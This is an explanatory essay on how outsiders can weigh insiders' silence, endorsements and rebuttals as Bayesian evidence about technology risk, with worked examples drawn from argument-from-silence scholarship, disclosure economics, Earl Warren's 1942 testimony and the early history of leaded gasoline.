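# Reading silence and dissent among insiders as evidence about technology risk

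## When silence counts as evidence

Debates about dangerous technologies often turn on what the people closest to the technology have and have not said about it. An insider is someone whose work gives them knowledge of a technology that the public lacks, such as a chemist at a fuel company or an engineer at an AI laboratory. An outsider is anyone who must judge the risk without that knowledge. Nearly every voter and legislator is an outsider, and so is the chemist when the subject is AI. Outsiders have to judge risk claims, which are specific statements that a technology causes, or may cause, a stated harm. An insider who publicly supports a risk claim is an endorser, and one who publicly disputes it is a rebutter. An insider who does neither publicly is silent, whatever they think or say in private.

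When someone makes a grave claim about a technology, most of the people who work on it usually say nothing. Out of several thousand, a dozen might endorse the claim and a few might rebut it. Outsiders cannot check the chemistry or the code, so the silence of the rest may seem like the best evidence available. It can be very good evidence or no evidence at all, depending on how probable the silence would be if the claim were true, compared with how probable it would be if the claim were false.

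### Few endorsers, few rebutters

People treat insiders' silence as evidence both for and against the claim. Few insiders have endorsed it. Some readers take this to mean that there is nothing in it, since the people who would know have raised no alarm, while others suspect that somebody has silenced them. Few insiders have rebutted the claim either, which could be read as a sign that they have no answer to it or that they think it too silly to need one.

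Logic textbooks call such inferences "arguments from ignorance", a supposed fallacy that goes back to John Locke. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare two examples: ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't, and a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. The ghost argument, which rests on a lack of rebutters, is absurd, but scientists routinely make arguments like the one about the drug, which rests on a lack of endorsers (nobody has come forward to call the drug harmful). Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, had already argued that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. They saw the ghost argument as a legitimate kind of inference whose particular premises and conclusion give it almost no force.

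Either a missing endorsement or a missing rebuttal can count as evidence, depending on the circumstances. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic. You ask the organiser whether Smith is coming and hear that Smith hasn't said he's not. You learn nothing from this if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has, Smith is coming. In between, your confidence should rise with the number of replies. The same psychologists had 72 Cardiff undergraduates rate arguments of this sort, and the ratings followed this pattern. Arguments from a missing denial averaged 3.36 on a scale from 0 to 10, which is low but well above zero. When the source was a library catalogue and the question was whether a book was on the shelf, a missing denial convinced the students more than a missing confirmation did (6.16 against 4.0), presumably because catalogues are good at recording which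 books are out. These ratings measure what the students found convincing and don't prove that they were right. Still, the picnic example shows why it matters whether anybody put an unrebutted risk claim to the insiders and whether they replied, since a claim that few of them have heard of will go unrebutted whether it is true or false.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that connects what someone believed before an observation with what they should believe after it. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

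odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, so even a striking observation with that ratio is not evidence for or against the claim.

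Suppose an outsider thinks a device is 20% likely to be dangerous. If it is dangerous, there is a 30% chance that no insider warns the public. If it is safe, that chance is 95% rather than 100%, because someone occasionally raises a false alarm. Months pass without a warning. The likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, so the odds that the device is dangerous fall from 0.25 to 0.079, and the probability falls from 20% to about 7%. The outsider can make this substantial update without learning anything about how the device works.

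A gag, a contract or a threat can keep insiders from speaking. If it raises the chance of silence about a dangerous device from 30% to 90%, and the chance of silence about a safe one stays at 95%, the ratio becomes 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The probability that the device is dangerous then falls only to about 19%. The outsider hears the same silence in both cases, but with the restriction in place, that silence would be much less surprising if the device were dangerous.

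The lack of rebuttals is also evidence. Suppose that the risk claim about this device is well known, and that the chance of hearing no rebuttal is 90% if the device is dangerous but only 40% if it is safe, because a manufacturer's engineers like to defend a good product. The lack of rebuttals then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.40, or 2.25, in favour of danger. If we treat the two silences as independent, which is a simplification, the odds of danger in the case without a gag are 0.25 × 0.32 × 2.25, or about 0.18, which is a probability of roughly 15%. That is about twice the 7% an outsider would get by counting only the missing warnings. Much of the disagreement between the four readers arises because each counts only one of the two silences.

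### When a missing warning should surprise you

Failing to find evidence for a hypothesis can be evidence against it, contrary to the popular motto that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used the motto in 2002 when UN inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it of life on other planets. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) shows that the motto is false under quite modest assumptions. If a piece of evidence is more probable when a hypothesis is true than when it is false, then failing to find it is less probable when the hypothesis is true, because the probabilities of finding and not finding it add up to 100% in each case. The likelihood ratio for not finding it is therefore below 1, and the hypothesis becomes less probable. For example, if a bear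 would probably have left tracks in the snow round the cabin, clean snow is evidence against a bear.

Stephens describes two ways the assumptions can fail. One is not looking. Someone who never goes outside will see no tracks whether or not a bear came by. Similarly, an outsider who has seen no warnings from insiders in two newspaper articles has hardly looked, because insiders also publish in technical journals and testify in court. The other is leaving out something you know. Stephens supposes that a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin. Clean snow is then equally likely whether or not a bear came by, so it is no longer evidence. A gag that stopped every warning would make insiders' silence uninformative in the same way. If some warnings could still get out, as in the example, silence would remain weak evidence.

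This gives the direction of the update. For its size one has to estimate how probable the evidence was, and archaeologists, who argue from absence for a living, have had to think about that. Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, considers a team that digs for signs that people lived at a site in some period. Call α the chance that the team finds a trace if one is there, and q the chance that a stray trace from the period lies in the ground even though nobody lived there. If an inhabited site always contains traces, finding nothing favours "uninhabited" over "inhabited" by a factor of

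(1 − αq) / (1 − α)

When q is 0.1, the factor is 1.1 for a poor search (α = 0.1) and nearly 5 for a careful excavation (α = 0.8). Wallach inverts the ratio used in the device example, so larger numbers here mean stronger evidence of absence. A starting probability of 20% falls to between 18% and 19% with a factor of 1.1, and to about 5% with a factor of 5.

Missing fossils are usually weak evidence that a species has died out, because few animals become fossils. Palaeontologists believed that the coelacanth, a fish that disappears from the fossil record 66 million years ago, was extinct until people found living ones in the twentieth century. Absence is stronger evidence for archaeologists in the southern Levant. Camel bones are common there only from the late tenth century BC, and researchers conclude that people brought in domestic camels around then. They kept that conclusion after finding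 one bone fragment in an earlier layer, since objects can move between layers. An insider's warning can mislead in the same way as a stray bone, and the 5% chance of a safe device drawing a warning allows for such false alarms.

The outsider's α is the chance that a real danger would have produced a warning the outsider could see. How strongly silence counts as evidence against danger depends on α, which no one can determine from the silence itself.

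### The historian's conditions

Historians have a much older version of the same test, called the argument from silence, which infers that an event did not happen because no writer of the time mentions it. The *Catholic Encyclopedia* of 1908, in an article on historical criticism hosted by New Advent, gives two conditions for this inference. If the event had happened, the writer would certainly have known of it, and would have mentioned it in the work at hand. When both conditions are beyond doubt, the article treats silence as equal to a formal denial. It compares such silence to honourable witnesses testifying in court that they never heard of an alleged fact they would certainly have known.

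A third condition is that the statement, if made, would have left a trace for later readers to find. Wallach cites the historian David Henige on what this requires: somebody must witness the event and record it, the record must survive, and somebody must then find and understand it.

Applied to technology, the conditions are that the insiders knew of the danger, had reason to speak about it, and would have been heard by the outsider. The chance that all three hold is the product of their probabilities. If each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that the outsider hears a warning about a real danger is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The outsider would therefore hear nothing about a real danger roughly half the time, even though each condition is likely to hold.

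The first condition fails more often than people expect. The encyclopedia's own example is St Augustine, who might have been expected to know the rules on consecrating bishops. Yet he became auxiliary bishop of Hippo in the 390s without knowing, as he later admitted, that the Council of Nicaea had forbidden that kind of consecration in 325. The same article argues that the silence of a single well-placed author can be enough, whereas Mabillon would not allow the argument unless one had every work by every author of the period. It also rejects Launoy's opposite view, that two centuries of general silence proved a story false. If no author in those centuries was writing about a subject that called for the story, their number adds nothing. Likewise, the number of silent engineers adds nothing if all five thousand have signed the same contract.

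When a lack of rebuttals is weak evidence that insiders accept a risk claim, it is usually because they had little reason to speak. An insider who thinks the claim is nonsense may not spend an afternoon rebutting it, since there is little to gain. Insiders who disagree are likely to say so when the claim threatens their funding or reputation, or when a legislature asks them about it directly.

### Silence as proof of a plot

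The opposite mistake is to treat silence as proof that somebody is hiding something. A well-known example is Earl Warren's testimony to a congressional committee in San Francisco on 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Pearl Harbor. Warren, then attorney general of California and later chief justice of the United States, said Japanese Americans might be planning mass sabotage. There had been no sabotage so far, and he called its absence "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" (*Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*). He said it persuaded him, perhaps more than any other factor, that the enemy had timed the sabotage for a later date. The chairman agreed that saboteurs would be fools to reveal their plans.

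*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a widely read essay on the rationality forum LessWrong, uses this testimony to make a point about probability. Saboteurs might well lie low for two months, but people who are not saboteurs are even more likely to commit no sabotage in that time. The likelihood ratio is therefore below 1, so the quiet counted against a plot. In general, the probability before an observation equals the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the device example without a gag, there is an 18% chance of a warning, which would raise the probability of danger to 78%, and an 82% chance of no warning, which would lower it to 7%. The weighted average is 20%, the outsider's starting probability. If one result would raise the probability, the other has to lower it, so speech and silence cannot both support the same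 claim.

Some readers of the essay think it is unfair to Warren. One commenter separates three possibilities: no saboteurs, scattered saboteurs acting on their own, and a disciplined organisation waiting for orders. As an invented example, suppose these start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the chance of two quiet months under each is 100%, 20% and 90%. After two quiet months, the probabilities are about 68%, 8% and 24%. The disciplined organisation has become slightly more probable, so these readers have a point. But the probability of saboteurs of any kind has dropped from 50% to 32%, and someone who watches only the hypothesis that frightens them most will miss that drop.

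Warren also relied on silence among insiders. He had asked roughly 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever informed them of disloyal activity. None had, and Warren called this "almost unbelievable", since Germans and Italians came forward readily. He did not consider that there might have been nothing to report. He had also just told the committee that state and local officers were under orders to leave such investigations to the FBI, so they were unlikely to have looked for disloyalty themselves. The government then removed and detained 120,000 people without individual review. A federal commission, whose findings the National Park Service publishes, later found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by a Japanese American.

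People who say that insiders' silence proves how bad things must be are reasoning about technology as Warren did. A gag can reduce or eliminate the reassurance that silence gives, but silence is evidence of danger only if it is more probable when the technology is dangerous than when it is safe. This could be true if, for example, only firms with something to hide gag their staff, but that needs its own evidence, such as the contracts. Insiders can also rebut claims of danger, so an outsider can consistently find both a warning and silence worrying if a rebuttal would have been reassuring. An outsider who would have discounted rebuttals too has no possible observation that could lower the probability of danger, so by the averaging rule no observation can raise it either.

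The first check on a particular silence is to calculate how many worried insiders would speak at all. The next checks are what the insiders know, who selected them, what they would lose by speaking, whether their private statements match their public ones, whether they hide their opinions from one another, and whether someone has already given a warning that nobody heeded. The section then considers the insiders who do speak, including those who turned out to be wrong. The last checks are what AI researchers report in confidential surveys and what the staff of AI companies say in public.

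## How to calculate what a silence is worth

Suppose 1,000 people work on a technology and somebody publishes a claim that it is dangerous. Over the next year, 20 of them endorse the claim, 10 rebut it and 970 say nothing. To use this as evidence, an outsider has to estimate how many of the 1,000 believe the claim, and then how strongly that level of belief supports it. Keeping the two estimates separate helps because they go wrong for different reasons. The first may be wrong because the people who speak differ from their silent colleagues, and the second because all 1,000 may share the same mistake.

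### From public statements to private belief

Let b be the share of insiders who believe the claim, and assume for now that everyone else disbelieves it. A speaking rate is the share of insiders holding a view who state it in public. If there are N insiders, and believers speak at rate q_e and disbelievers at rate q_r, an outsider should expect to see

endorsers = N × b × q_e

rebutters = N × (1 − b) × q_r

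Dividing the top line by the bottom one removes N. Rearranging then gives the odds that an insider picked at random believes the claim:

b / (1 − b) = (endorsers / rebutters) × (q_r / q_e)

The example has twice as many endorsers as rebutters, so the odds are 2 × (q_r / q_e). The table gives these odds for three cases, along with the speaking rates that would produce 20 endorsers and 10 rebutters.

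| Who speaks more readily | Share who believe the claim | Believers who speak | Disbelievers who speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Disbelievers, by five times | 91% | 2.2% | 11% |
| Believers, by five times | 29% | 7.0% | 1.4% |

If disbelievers are more likely to speak publicly, belief must be more common than the public statements suggest, because each person who publicly disagrees represents only about nine people, while each person who publicly agrees represents about 45.

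All three rows fit the outsider's counts equally well, because there are two equations and three unknowns. On their own, the counts show only that at least 20 people believe the claim and at least 10 don't, so b could be anywhere from 2% to 99%. Chance adds uncertainty too. Even if the outsider knew that the rates were equal, 20 and 10 are small numbers, and a standard 95% interval for b would run from about 48% to 81%.

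The formula fails when nobody speaks, since it then divides zero by zero. An outsider can still calculate how likely total silence would be. Suppose each believer independently has a 1% chance of speaking. If 300 of the 1,000 believe the claim, the chance that none of them speaks is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If only 30 believe it, the chance is 74%. Total silence is therefore evidence for 30 believers over 300, by a factor of about 15. But if each believer has only a one in a thousand chance of speaking, the chances of total silence are 74% and 97%, and the factor is just 1.3.

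Online marketplaces have the same problem with customer ratings. Dellarocas and Wood, in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, point out that traders may be more inclined to report some outcomes than others, so public ratings can give a distorted picture of how trades went. Their correction works on sites where both the buyer and the seller can leave feedback. A second witness to the same event helps the analyst estimate how often people who saw something kept quiet about it.

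Once an analyst knows how people decide to speak, even a biased record can be very informative. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) modeled when eBay buyers leave a rating, using a survey and eBay's records to set the model's parameters. In their model, after 25 transactions, buyers can identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time despite the bias in the ratings. Outsiders judging a technology are much worse off, because they have no company records of who kept quiet and because risk claims, unlike eBay transactions, are not repeated by thousands of people every day.

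### Working with a range of rates

An outsider who can't measure the speaking rates may still be able to bound them by looking at what largely determines them, such as contracts, careers and the fear of retaliation, which a later section covers. Suppose the outsider concludes that disbelievers are between two and five times as ready to speak as believers. The share who believe the claim is then between 80% and 91%. If the outsider can't tell which side speaks more readily, and allows for a factor of five either way, the range is 29% to 91%.

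Finding more speakers does not narrow that second range. If a journalist found another 20 endorsers and 10 rebutters, the ratio of endorsers to rebutters would still be 2. Learning which side has more to lose by speaking would do far more to narrow it.

Historians have also had to work with ranges, because nobody can measure how likely an ancient author was to mention something. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, follows the philosopher Timothy McGrew in putting a probability on each of the historian's three conditions (knowledge, recording and survival), and suggests using the highest and lowest values the evidence could justify. His example is the Victorian critic Walter Cassels's argument that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John. Most of Papias's writing is lost, so Cassels relied on Eusebius, a later church historian, who does not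 mention Papias referring to either gospel.

As J. B. Lightfoot objected at the time, this argument relies on what one man doesn't report about what another man said. It therefore needs six conditions to hold, three for each writer. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that Papias did not know these gospels. If each condition has a 95% chance of holding, the silence raises that confidence to 79%. At 80% each, it rises only to about 58%, and at 60% each, it hardly changes.

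Most outsiders are in this position with technology, since they learn what insiders think mainly from journalists. Before an outsider can read that engineers are worried, an engineer has to notice the danger and put a warning on record, a reporter has to find it and write about it, and the outsider has to come across the article. If any of these steps fails, the outsider won't read about the danger this way. Outsiders should therefore look for insiders' own statements before counting endorsers and rebutters.

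### Degrees of belief and strengths of claim

So far we have assumed that every insider either believes the claim or disbelieves it. But people hold beliefs in degrees, and those with middling beliefs probably have the least reason to speak. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes a 2011 simulation model by Erik Olsson in which each agent asserts a claim when its confidence passes some threshold, denies the claim when it is equally confident that the claim is false, and otherwise stays silent.

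Suppose the threshold is 90% and all 1,000 insiders follow this rule. The 20 endorsers are more than 90% confident that the technology is dangerous, the 10 rebutters are less than 10% confident, and the other 970 are in between. The average among those 970 could be 15% or 85%, and the public would hear the same thing. If it were around 40%, the typical insider would see a serious chance of harm and say nothing. Calling that person a believer or a disbeliever would leave out most of what an outsider wants to know.

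People also endorse claims of different strength. Of the 20 endorsers, perhaps 15 signed a letter calling for more research into the danger and only 5 said that the technology is harming people now. For the stronger claim, the ratio of endorsers to rebutters is 5 to 10 rather than 20 to 10, and at equal speaking rates the share of believers drops from 67% to 33%. The rebutters need sorting too, since someone who disputes the stronger claim may agree with the letter. The formula works only if both counts refer to the same claim, so an outsider should write that claim down before counting.

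### From belief to truth

Suppose an outsider estimates that 67% of insiders believe the claim. Whether this supports the claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that level of belief if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If a field mostly attracts people who already worry about its product, two thirds of them might believe the claim whether or not it is true, and their belief would then be no evidence.

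Suppose each insider judges only slightly better than a coin toss, with a 60% chance of believing the claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Each believer then raises the odds on the claim by a factor of 1.5, and each disbeliever lowers them by the same factor. If there are 667 believers and 333 disbelievers, all judging independently, the surplus of 334 believers gives a likelihood ratio of more than 10^58 in favour of the claim, which is more confidence than a head count can justify.

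The mistake is in the word "independently". Insiders took the same courses and read the same papers, and often they rely on the same few data sets. When one of them is wrong, others tend to be wrong in the same direction. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two insiders, from 0 if their errors are unrelated to 1 if they always err together. Variance measures how widely estimates scatter. The average of n independent opinions has 1/n of the variance of a single opinion, but if the errors are correlated it has (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The n opinions are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

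effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 people and a correlation ρ of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At this correlation, 100 insiders count as about 9 and a million count as about 10. Only shared error counts towards ρ, so agreement does not by itself make experts redundant, since they may agree because they are all correct.

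Ten effective opinions, split two to one, give a surplus of about 3.3 believers and a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. This combines the two formulas only roughly, but the result is at least believable. An outsider who started at 20% would move to 49%. The table shows the three cases from stage one to the end.

| Who speaks more readily | Share who believe the claim | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from 20% |
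|---|---|---|---|
| Believers, by five times | 29% | 0.18 | 4% |
| Neither | 67% | 3.9 | 49% |
| Disbelievers, by five times | 91% | 28 | 87% |

The same 30 public statements can therefore leave a reasonable outsider almost sure that the technology is safe or fairly sure that it is dangerous, depending on a ratio that nobody has measured. The correlation also matters a great deal. At 0.01, the 1,000 insiders would count as 91 and the middle row's ratio would be over 200,000, while at 0.5 they would count as 2 and the ratio would be 1.3.

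A single correlation figure also doesn't show where the dependence comes from. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish between sources that share evidence, share a background, or have conferred with each other. In their main example, two friends tell you that a storm is coming. The forecasts they rely on are right 80% of the time and, judging by the example's numbers, each friend passes a forecast on correctly 80% of the time. The first friend's report raises your confidence in a storm from 50% to 68%. The second raises it to 82% if the friends heard separate forecasts, but only to 76% if they heard the same one.

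If both friends heard the same forecast, the second friend mostly makes you surer of what the forecast was. On these numbers, you go from 80% to 94% sure that it predicted a storm. A thousand friends who had heard it could make you certain of that, but your confidence in the storm itself would never pass 80%. If a thousand engineers all rely on one internal safety study, their agreement is excellent evidence of what the study found, but it can't make the study more reliable. Pilditch and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people failed to notice this redundancy.

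Conferring is harder to account for. Suppose both friends talk to a third, Danny, and you hear only from Danny. How much you should trust his report depends on whether the friends had separate forecasts. The standard method can't calculate how much to discount the report, because whoever builds the model has to specify how Danny responds to the two friends, which already assumes an answer. Insiders talk to each other all the time, so any value of ρ for a real profession is a guess, and an outsider should try several.

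### Missing arguments

Counting speakers ignores what they say. An endorser may publish a detailed argument that outsiders can examine, and a good argument is just as strong if only one person makes it. Failing to find a good argument for a claim can also make the claim less probable, as Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove for certain conditions in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*.

Failing to find a good argument for a claim is evidence against it if these conditions hold. You must be unsure how many good arguments exist. A larger number must make the claim more probable and a search less likely to come up empty. Finally, once you know how many exist, failing to find one must not change the claim's probability.

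For example, suppose there are either two good arguments for a risk claim or none, with equal probability. The claim is 60% likely to be true if there are two and 10% likely if there are none, so its initial probability is 35%. Capable people then look for arguments, with a 70% chance of finding at least one if two exist, and find nothing. The probability that there are two good arguments falls from 50% to 23%, and the probability of the claim falls to about 22%. If nobody competent had looked, the probability of the claim would have stayed at 35%.

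If the lack of a good argument for a claim lowers its probability, the lack of a good argument against it should raise that probability. Eva and Hartmann accept this objection as a serious restriction, since someone who notices only the arguments missing from one side has left out half of the evidence. Eva and Hartmann make an exception for cases where only one side could be expected to offer arguments. Their example comes from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who thought that by a proof that there are no green goblins, people mean only that there is no reason to believe in them.

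Risk claims rarely qualify for that exception, since a manufacturer can run tests and publish the results. If endorsers have given a specific argument, and capable insiders with a motive to refute it have tried and failed, that failure supports the claim even if there are few endorsers. Without a specific argument, there may be nothing to refute.

### One source who won't answer

When a well-placed person declines to answer a direct question, an outsider who knows what that person would have liked to say can sometimes infer a good deal from the silence. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) models this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. In the model, a source's expertise affects whether they have a belief about the claim. The source also wants, more or less strongly, the audience to believe one thing or the other.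 Finally, the source is under some pressure to be accurate, which is strong under oath and weak at a party.

In the model, sources say what they believe if they have no strong wish either way or if their wish matches their belief. Sources with neither a belief nor a strong wish say nothing. If the wish and the belief conflict, sources lie when the pressure to be accurate is weak and stay silent when it is strong. Sources who know nothing but have a strong wish likewise say what suits them under weak pressure and stay silent under strong pressure. Silence is therefore a sign that a source either knows nothing or wants to say something they can't honestly say.

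A company scientist at a public inquiry would much rather that a risk claim were false. The claim starts with a 50% probability, and we assume an 80% chance for each of four conditions: the scientist is an expert, has a strong preference, prefers the claim to be false, and is under high pressure to be accurate. Under the model's rules, the scientist's silence raises the claim's probability to 68%. If the chance of expertise is only 20%, the probability rises to 53%, because ignorance could easily explain the silence.

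Young and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In one study, 325 British adults read eight short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about a tax reform. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament with no role in finance, and the question came either in parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The question was either whether the reform had made the country richer or whether it had worsened the debt. Another 49 people estimated the politicians' expertise, motives and constraints, and the researchers fed these estimates into the model. Its predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers across the eight dialogues. Eight averages are not many, but the model got the direction and rough size of the changes right.

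The model did less well in another study, where 185 people judged whether an employee named Carl had committed a workplace offence after a colleague, Keith, refused to answer a question about it. When Keith was Carl's friend, people took the silence as a sign of guilt, as the model predicts. When Keith was Carl's enemy, they leaned less towards guilt, which also fits. But an enemy's silence counted most in Carl's favour when Keith rarely saw Carl, and when the question came at a party. The model predicts that it should count most when Keith worked with Carl every day and the question came at an official inquiry. A programming error also lost nearly half of the intended observations, though apparently at random.

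The researchers suggest that people expected Keith to hold back out of loyalty, or for fear of how colleagues would react, but they have not yet found a version of the model that includes loyalty and reproduces the results. This is a problem for studying technology risk, because Keith the enemy resembles a worried engineer, who has something damaging to say and colleagues to answer to. The model works better for people with a motive to deny a danger, such as company spokesmen. It also assumes that somebody asked the source. Most insiders never face a direct question about a risk claim, so their silence is not a refusal to answer. If a contract forbids the source to speak, the model needs another variable to account for it, and the silence carries less weight.

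### When a company publishes nothing

Economists have a stronger result about sellers who stay silent about their products. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of apples in closed boxes that can each hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can choose whether to label it, but can't lie. If there is no label, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would have gained by writing "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six.

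For example, a product might come in five equally common grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). If buyers assume that an unlabelled product is average, they pay the price of grade 3, so sellers of grades 4 and 5 publish their grades to get more. The unlabelled products are then grades 1 to 3, with an average of 2, and once buyers realise this, sellers of grade 3 publish too. Then sellers of grade 2 do the same, and only the worst grade is left unlabelled. Economists call this unravelling.

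In the same year, Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts but can't misstate them. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", Milgrom's term for assuming that the salesman withholds information only when it is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

By this reasoning, a firm that publishes no safety results for a dangerous technology would have bad ones. That follows only if disclosure costs next to nothing, buyers can check what is disclosed and tell when something is missing, and they know that the seller has the information. A count of apples meets these conditions, but a claim that a chemical causes no harm over thirty years does not, because nobody can check it at the time of sale.

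Grossman looks at warranties as evidence of qualities that nobody can check in advance. A seller who knows that a product is reliable can cheaply promise to pay if it breaks, so offering less than full cover gives buyers reason to doubt the product. Similarly, an outsider can ask whether a firm that calls its technology safe will accept liability for the harm in question. A refusal is weaker evidence than Grossman's model implies, because he assumes that customers can't affect whether the product fails and that everyone can see when it has.

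In practice, sellers often don't disclose, and Dranove and Jin (2010) treat the failure of unravelling as one of the main theoretical questions in their review of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. Part of the explanation is that buyers are too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acted on whatever the sender had disclosed. The experimenters also asked senders and receivers what they believed, to distinguish mistaken beliefs from careless choices.

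Senders revealed good news but withheld bad news, whereas the unravelling argument implies that all but those with the worst news will disclose it. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, in both their actions and their stated beliefs. Senders hid bad news because hiding it worked. On average they predicted receivers' reactions correctly, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback, and outsiders judging a new technology seldom get any feedback before harm occurs.

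Sellers can also withhold bad news from perfectly rational buyers if some sellers don't know how good their product is. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this works because buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has bad news or no news. Suppose a device is 20% likely to be dangerous, and any firm that has tested it publishes a good result and buries a bad one. If outsiders are certain that the firm has run the test, silence means that the device is dangerous. If there is a 60% chance that the firm has tested it, silence raises the probability of danger from 20% to 38%. If the chance is 10%, the probability rises only to about 22%. A firm that would rather not know can therefore stay silent with very little harm to its reputation, unless outsiders can find out whether it ran the test.

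## Check what the insiders know and who selected them: leaded gasoline

The makers of leaded gasoline had not tested its effect on public health. In December 1922, weeks before the fuel went on sale, the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chairman of the chemical company DuPont whether anyone had considered that effect. Thomas Midgley, whose team at General Motors had discovered the additive, replied that they had considered it seriously but had "no actual experimental data". Even so, he expected the average street to contain too little lead to detect. The historians Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A 'Gift of God'?*, found this exchange in government archives.

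An outsider can check two things before treating insiders' calm as evidence of safety: whether the insiders had the knowledge that would have revealed the danger, and whether something had settled their opinion in advance, such as who hired them, who paid for their research or what drew them to the field. The experts on leaded gasoline failed both checks. For about forty years, few of them publicly disputed that the fuel was safe for the public, even though it was not. A systematic review, *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, attributes to leaded gasoline a worldwide epidemic of lead poisoning that lowered children's IQs and caused millions of early deaths. No level of lead is now considered safe.

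### An additive and its first casualties

An engine gets more work out of its fuel if the pistons squeeze the mixture of gasoline and air harder before the spark. But with ordinary gasoline, the squeezed mixture burned too suddenly, and the engine knocked. Adding tetraethyl lead, about one part in 1,300, stopped the knocking. General Motors had DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey make the compound, and leaded gasoline went on sale on 1 February 1923. A new company, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, later took over the marketing.

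In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, had already written to warn an assistant surgeon general that the fuel was a serious menace to public health and that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The assistant surgeon general wanted experiments. The director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. He recommended relying on the industry for data.

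General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. Rosner and Markowitz show from the contracts that the company first asked the bureau not to give the press progress reports. By June 1924 it had obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl requested and received the right to approve them. The bureau's staff even avoided the word "lead" in letters to each other, in case one leaked.

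In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at the General Motors site in Dayton, Ohio, and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, where so many workers had hallucinated insects that they called it "the House of the Butterflies". New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned the fuel. The day after the fifth Bayway death, the Bureau of Mines published its preliminary findings, describing the danger to the public from lead in the streets as seemingly remote.

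The deaths proved that concentrated tetraethyl lead could kill the people who made it, but they did not show whether breathing much smaller doses for years would harm everyone else. A chemist at Deepwater knew a great deal about the compound but had no special knowledge of the effects of long-term, low-dose exposure.

### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and on 20 May Cumming brought industry, labour and public health experts together in Washington. The speeches are in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) on tetraethyl lead.

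Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had worked on poison gases during the First World War, was the industry's strongest critic. He had measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets, which let him estimate how much exhaust people breathed. From the lead content of the fuel, he calculated that a person in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech he gave the month before, in which he predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public or the government noticed.

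Alice Hamilton of Harvard, one of the country's foremost experts on lead, thought precautions might work inside a factory. "But how are you going to control the whole country?" she asked.

Robert Kehoe, a young physician from Cincinnati whom General Motors had hired a year earlier to investigate hazards in the plants, spoke for the industry. He promised that the company would stop selling the fuel immediately if anybody could show an actual danger to the public, but said that something so valuable should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions". Joseph Aub of Harvard, by contrast, thought somebody should first prove that the fuel's lead would not poison people. He reckoned that treating all the country's gasoline would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year.

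Most of the public health officials sided with Kehoe on this point. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in the statistics of large cities would justify a ban. He may well have been right about the statistics, but leaded gasoline had been on sale for only 27 months.

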